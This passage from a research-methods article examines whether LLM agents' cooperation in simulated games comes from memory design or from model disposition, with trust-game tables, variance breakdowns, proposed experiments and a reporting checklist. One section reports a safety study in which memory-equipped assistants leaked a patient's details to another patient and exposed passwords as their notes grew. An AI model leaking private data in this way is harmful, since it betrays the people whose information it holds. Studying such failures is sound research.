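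That makes memory an unlikely cause, but the model's inaction could still come from the town's interface rather than its own character. The town accepts only tool calls, one at a time, and discards ordinary text. A model that tends to write a sensible plan in prose instead of calling the recharging tool would starve in this town but do well in one that acted on written plans.

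## Experiments that separate memory from disposition

The number of past rounds that two models see can change which one looks more cooperative. When Liu and colleagues showed agents the last 2 rounds of the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 92.7% of the time and Mistral-7B 37.8%. When agents saw the last 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 7.3% of the time and Mistral-7B 34.8%. Two researchers could therefore both measure cooperation correctly and disagree about which model is more cooperative, if one tested only the short window and the other only the long one.

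The table gives the cooperation rates, in percent, for all seven models.

| Model | 2 rounds | 80 rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 98.0 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7 | 7.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 30.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 28.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 23.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 36.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
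| Average | 57.7 | 23.2 | 40.5 |

### How much is the model and how much the memory?

The 14 rates differ because the models differ, because the windows differ, and because the models react differently to the same change of window (the interaction). Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, puts a number on each of these:

1. Subtract the overall average, 40.5, from each of the 14 rates, square the differences and add them up. The total is 15,827.
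2. Do the same with each model's average, counting it twice because there are two windows. This gives 9,107 for the model, or 58% of the total.
3. Do the same with each window's average, counting it seven times because there are seven models. This gives 4,176 for the memory, or 26%.
4. The remainder, 2,544 or 16%, is the interaction.

When the window grew from 2 rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-120B lost 85.4 points and Qwen gained 0.3. If the longer window had affected every model equally, each would have lost 34.5 points. The interaction between model and window length measures departures from that equal effect, and chance differences between the three runs per condition would explain less than 1% of it.

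The model seems to matter more than twice as much as the memory only when Qwen is included. If we drop Qwen and repeat the steps with the same data for the other six models, the total falls to 8,065, of which the model accounts for 1,345 (17%), the memory for 4,884 (61%) and the interaction for 1,836 (23%). Qwen cooperated so much more than the rest that it accounted for almost three quarters of the model's original share.

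The choice of windows and of game matters just as much. These are the shares, in percent, for four selections from the same published data:

| Selection | Model | Memory | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, seven models, 2 and 80 rounds | 58 | 26 | 16 |
| Trust game, without Qwen, 2 and 80 rounds | 17 | 61 | 23 |
| Trust game, seven models, 40 and 80 rounds | Over 99 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
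| Prisoner's dilemma, seven models, 2 and 80 rounds | 55 | 8 | 37 |

Most of the drop in cooperation in the trust game has happened by the time the memory window reaches 40 rounds, so comparing only 40 with 80 would make memory look irrelevant. A statement such as "disposition explains 58% of cooperation" is therefore meaningless unless the reader knows which models and windows were compared. The change in each model's own cooperation rate is more informative because it doesn't depend on which other models are in the study. Between windows of 2 and 80 rounds, the rate fell by 85 points for GPT-OSS-120B, by 42 to 44 points each for Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout and Gemma, and by 25 points for GPT-OSS-20B, while it hardly changed for Mistral and Qwen.

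### Running every model with every memory

A window of 2 and a window of 80 differ only in size. A fuller experiment would run several models with several memory architectures, such as a window, scored retrieval and a rolling summary, while keeping the game and instructions the same. None of the studies described so far did this. Liu and colleagues varied only the window size, and Emergence World ran different models on one memory system.

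The results would support the disposition view if the models kept the same order, with the same gaps in cooperation, across memory architectures. They would support the memory view if the models' cooperation rates changed together across architectures and differed little within each one. A reversal in order, like the one between GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral, would support the joint view.

Such an experiment needs several models, because one may be an exception. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* reported no significant effect of the memory window in its social network, but its main test used only GPT-5.2. The later version, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, ran four models and measured how strongly agents interacted with others who shared their opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing the window shifted this score by 0.009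 for GPT-5.2, which was again not significant, but by significant amounts for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.063), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.080) and DeepSeek (0.092). The study didn't test cooperation, but it shows that a test on one model can miss an effect that other models show.

An exercise in *Agentic Large Language Models* comes close to separating memory from disposition. It gives students a standard memory and a negativity-biased one to combine with different personality descriptions. Students could also change the model to make it a test of disposition.

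### Giving one model's notes to another

Running every combination still doesn't separate the notes a model writes from the way it acts on them, which was also the difficulty with Grok in Emergence World. To separate the two, researchers could do the following:

1. Take one log of events between two agents, in which the partner cooperates most of the time and defects occasionally.
2. Have each model write notes from that log, with the same instructions.
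3. Remove the log, and have each model choose its next move from each set of notes.

The table shows two invented sets of results for models P and Q, as cooperation rates in percent.

| Who writes the notes | Who chooses the move | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 80 | 80 |
| P | Q | 70 | 40 |
| Q | P | 40 | 70 |
| Q | Q | 30 | 30 |

An ordinary experiment produces only the top and bottom rows, which are the same in both cases, and would show P cooperating 50 points more than Q. In case 1, Q cooperates almost as much as P when it reads P's notes, so most of the gap comes from what Q writes, and replacing its notes with a plain log might close it. In case 2, Q defects more than P no matter who wrote the notes, which is closer to what people mean by a disposition.

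Abdurahman and colleagues used this kind of swap to test skill at Werewolf and found that changing the writer of the profiles mattered less than changing the player. For cooperation, the swap has to use a frozen copy of the memory, with saving turned off during the test. Otherwise, Q would soon add its own notes to P's, and after a few rounds no one could tell whose memory it was.

### Replaying one history to every model

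In a normal game, a model that defects early later reads a worse record than one that doesn't. Researchers can remove this difference by repeatedly showing every model the same history and asking only for the next move. Pal and colleagues did this with histories of one and two rounds. The same test with 80-round histories would show whether Mistral and GPT-OSS-120B react differently to the same long record or had only built up different records.

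If the models respond alike to a shared history, their different cooperation rates must come from the paths their games took; otherwise, the models differ in how they interpret the record. The histories should come from games played by all the models in the test, because a model that always cooperates may respond unusually to a record of its own defections.

Showing a model invented memories measures how it reacts to a situation, not how often the situation comes up, and the two can favor opposite outcomes. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) re-created a published naming game with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In this game, 24 agents meet in random pairs and each names either M or Q. A match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50, and each agent sees its last five meetings. The researchers first showed the model invented memories and recorded 16,800 choices. In a test with mirror-image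 memories, the model leaned toward M. They then ran the full game 20 times, and the population settled on M in only 7 runs.

Seven of 20 runs is close enough to an even split that this contradiction could be chance. A second contradiction is harder to attribute to chance. When the prompt addressed the model as a player instead of an outside observer, the same test leaned toward Q, but all 20 populations settled on M. So a forgiving answer to a replayed history doesn't guarantee that a long game between copies of the model will recover from a defection.

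### Changing one thing in the record

The researcher can also change only what the record contains, keeping its length and the model the same. Liu and colleagues did this when they replaced old rounds with invented cooperation, but that edit both hid the defections and added a friendly past, so smaller edits would be easier to interpret. In the story of Ana and Ben, the researcher could swap the order of the two defections so that Ana appears to have started the quarrel, delete Ben's apology, or replace "Ben kept the takings on day 12" with "Ben can't be relied on with money".

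If one of these edits changes Ana's next move, what looked like a grudge depends on the edited detail, and a memory design that loses that detail will change the agent's behaviour. If none of them does, the model may have a stable way of treating partners, or it may be ignoring that part of the prompt. The researcher can check by asking the model who defected first. A wrong answer would suggest that the model never used the information, so the result would be weak evidence about its disposition.

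Downes and colleagues changed how the record was presented but not its content. They listed the five meetings from oldest to newest instead of newest to oldest, or rewrote the table as a narrative or in a format for computer code. With invented memories, each change reduced or reversed the model's lean toward M. In the full game, M won between 30% and 45% of the runs, compared with 35% for the original table. With 20 runs each, the margins of error are about 20 points either way, so these results rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

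### One betrayal, then repair

A scripted program can play the partner, so that the model's moves don't affect when the partner defects. For example, the partner could cooperate for 20 rounds, defect in round 21 and then cooperate until the end, and the researcher could run this game with memory windows of 5, 20 and 80 rounds.

This test, like the one with five opening defections, shows whether an agent takes longer to forgive as its window grows. An agent that forgives only by forgetting would return to cooperation in round 27, 42 or 102, depending on the window, so the game needs to last about 120 rounds. If a longer window delays one model's return to cooperation but not another's, that supports the joint view.

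An agent that never goes back to cooperating after its partner defects could be greedy rather than unforgiving. Researchers can check this by adding a second game in which the partner never defects, as Akata and colleagues did with GPT-4. Only the difference in the agent's behavior between the two games is a response to the defection. The prompts in that study always included every previous round, though, so the results don't show whether GPT-4 would have forgiven a defection it could no longer see.

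If players can send messages, having the partner apologize would show whether a model forgives because of what the partner says or how the partner acts afterward. It would also distinguish between memory designs, since a log of moves doesn't record an apology.

### Lessons from a safety study

The most careful recent work on how accumulating memory changes agents concerns safety, not cooperation. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that office assistants with a memory broke safety rules more often than the same assistants without one, and that the rate rose as the memory grew, even though no one was attacking the assistants. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice includes one diabetic patient's details in its reply to another.

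Violations can also rise for reasons unrelated to memory. In a mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated over 20 months whether or not the agent had a memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 requests, without adding to the memory during the test. They also ran each request with no memory, and counted a violation only if the run with memory was unsafe and the run without it was safe.

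In a simulated town, the agents' memories and their surroundings change together. Violations in the Gemini world of Emergence World more than doubled over time, and either change could explain the increase. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by saving the agents' memories on day 2 and day 14 and putting both sets through the same scenes.

The order of events mattered less than their content. When the researchers shuffled the interactions before building the memory, violations still rose with memory size. The exception was MemTree, which stores notes in a branching structure. Its violation rate dropped a lot after a full shuffle.

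They also rated eight memory architectures from 0 to 1 on six properties, without looking at the safety results. The table shows four of these properties for the five architectures whose results the paper highlights. Three are useful for describing any agent. The forgetting rate is how quickly stored information becomes inaccessible, the summarisation level is how much of the retrieved text is condensed instead of in its original wording, and recency bias is how strongly retrieval favours new items. The fourth, semantic retrieval, is how far the search relies on similarity of meaning.

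| Architecture | Forgetting rate | Summarisation level | Recency bias | Semantic retrieval | Violations as memory grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term window | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | About level |
| Long-term store | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Rose steeply |
| Generative Agents | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Rose steeply |
| Self-Controlled Memory | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Rose steeply |
| MemTree | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Rose steeply |

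The ratings fit the paper's claim that searching widely through old material is risky. They fit its claim about summaries less well. The long-term store's rating rose steeply even though it returns only original text. The paper names Generative Agents as a design that often returns condensed text, but rates it at 0.15, below two designs it doesn't single out for this.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The architectures whose violation rates rose most steeply reached 30% to 50% on two sets of invented emails. But a language model judged the replies, and a person who checked 161 of the violations it attributed to memory confirmed only 81. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these false alarms can't create a rising trend, because they don't depend on how much the memory holds. In their own data, however, the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies written without memory and 17% of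 those written with it, so false alarms may also become more common as memory grows.

A second experiment tested agents that run programs on a user's computer and keep their notes in text files. The researchers kept the risky note the same and added up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes around it. In all seven combinations of model and software tested, the agents exposed passwords or similar secrets more often as the notes grew. GPT-5.4 did so in 2 of 20 test cases in one program and 6 of 20 in the other. The difference is only four cases, but this kind of interaction between model and software makes a single score for a model unreliable.

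Ratings like these would help readers compare agents, but they can't replace the actual settings. A 2-round window and an 80-round window both return recent entries word for word, so they would get the same ratings for summarisation level and recency bias, although GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation differed by 85 points between them. The forgetting rates also depend on judgment. For example, Generative Agents and Self-Controlled Memory scored 0.4 although they keep every original entry. Measured values would be clearer, such as the share of events from 50 rounds ago that can still reach the prompt.

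### What papers disclose about memory

No guideline requires researchers who simulate societies with language models to describe the agents' memory. The field's main reporting template, the ODD protocol, dates from 2006 and covers simulations in which equations or fixed rules determine what agents do. It has no section on how a program builds a prompt.

Downes and colleagues propose an extension under which researchers would report how much history each model call includes, the rule for shortening or summarising it, the token limit, and what the program drops first at that limit. They also reviewed 28 published simulations and asked whether a stranger could rebuild each one from the paper and its linked material. The table shows how many papers gave each detail. The totals differ because not every item applied to every paper.

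| Detail | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much history reaches the prompt | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| Rule for shortening or summarising it | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Limit on tokens, and what goes first | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| How the program turns stored data into text | 11 | 6 | 5 |

More than half of the papers don't make clear how much the agents remembered. The study of games by Akata and colleagues left 10 choices unspecified, the fewest of any paper, and the study by Fontana and colleagues left 13. *Artificial Leviathan*, which did vary its agents' memory, left 28. One person did all the scoring, so the exact counts could change with another scorer. Several of the papers also appear in the results above.

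A paper can also include details that are easy to miss. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* says in its main text that each prompt includes an agent's most salient memories, and refers to the appendix for more. Someone who rebuilt the program from the main text alone would probably score memories by importance, which the original doesn't do.

The proposed extension asks for full documentation of the main call, which chooses the agent's action, but only a short list of the others, such as the calls that write reflections or summaries. When an agent writes its own memory, those other calls may determine how it treats a partner, so they need equally full documentation.

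*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* offers a different tool, a card on which researchers state their claim, choose which design choices to vary, decide in advance what would count as the claim holding up, and then report the results. The options include memory length, retrieval, summarising and forgetting, but researchers may skip them. The earlier version of the paper suggests that, for a claim about cooperation as a stable strategy, checking personas and the framing of the game matters more than checking the memory format, on the grounds that the format affects only how the agent recalls history. That advice fits the paper's evidence, which came from ten-round games in which only the memory's layout changed, but it doesn't extend to long games or to memories that drop or rewrite events.

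### A short reporting list

A paper that draws conclusions about how cooperative, forgiving or vengeful a model is should report:

1. One complete prompt from late in a game, exactly as the model received it.
2. How many past events the prompt can hold, the limit in tokens, and what the program drops first.
3. How the program selects events, with the formula and its constants.
4. Which model writes any notes or summaries, with what instructions, how often, and whether it can change or delete old ones.
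5. Each model's cooperation rate with at least two memory settings and with no memory, along with the number of runs and the spread between them.

The first four items require no extra runs. Downes and colleagues documented their study in one configuration file, though they haven't measured how long this takes other researchers. Item 3 needs precise wording because "the agent retrieves relevant memories" could describe two systems that perform quite differently. Sheverev and colleagues found that adding keyword search to search by meaning improved some memory systems more than any other change they made.

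The fifth item costs money because it requires more runs. Adding a second memory setting to a study that has only one doubles the number of runs, and adding a no-memory condition as well triples it. How many runs each setting needs depends on how much the results vary. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, as in the trust game at 80 rounds, three runs per setting are enough to detect a 20-point difference. If it is 25 points, about what Llama-4-Scout showed in the public goods game at 80 rounds, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 25 runs per setting. Showing that the change of memory has an effect 20 points larger in one model than in another requires about 50 runs per setting.

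The five designs require very different numbers of model calls. This table gives rough counts for a study of four models. It assumes 20 histories with 50 answers each for designs that use fixed histories, and 25 games per combination for designs that use full games.

| Design | What the study runs | Calls to the models |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying one history | 4 models, 20 histories | 4,000 |
| Changing one thing in the record | The same, with an original and an edited version | 8,000 |
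| Giving one model's notes to another | 4 writers, 4 readers, 20 histories | About 16,000 |
| Every model with every memory | 3 memory designs, 100 rounds, two agents | 60,000 |
| One betrayal, then repair | 3 windows, 120 rounds, with and without the betrayal | 72,000 |

These numbers are modest for the field. Downes and colleagues made about 32,000 calls for the full runs of their naming game, and the main sweep by Liu and colleagues covered 756 games of 500 rounds each, with two or three agents per game. A group with little money could still afford the first three designs, because they don't require full games. It could also test two well-separated windows instead of nine.

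*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* answers the objection about cost by asking only for the checks that a paper's claim requires. A paper that claims only that simulated agents can fall into a feud could leave out the fifth item if it names the memory setting it used. A paper that ranks models by how well they cooperate needs the fifth item, because a different memory setting might reverse the ranking.
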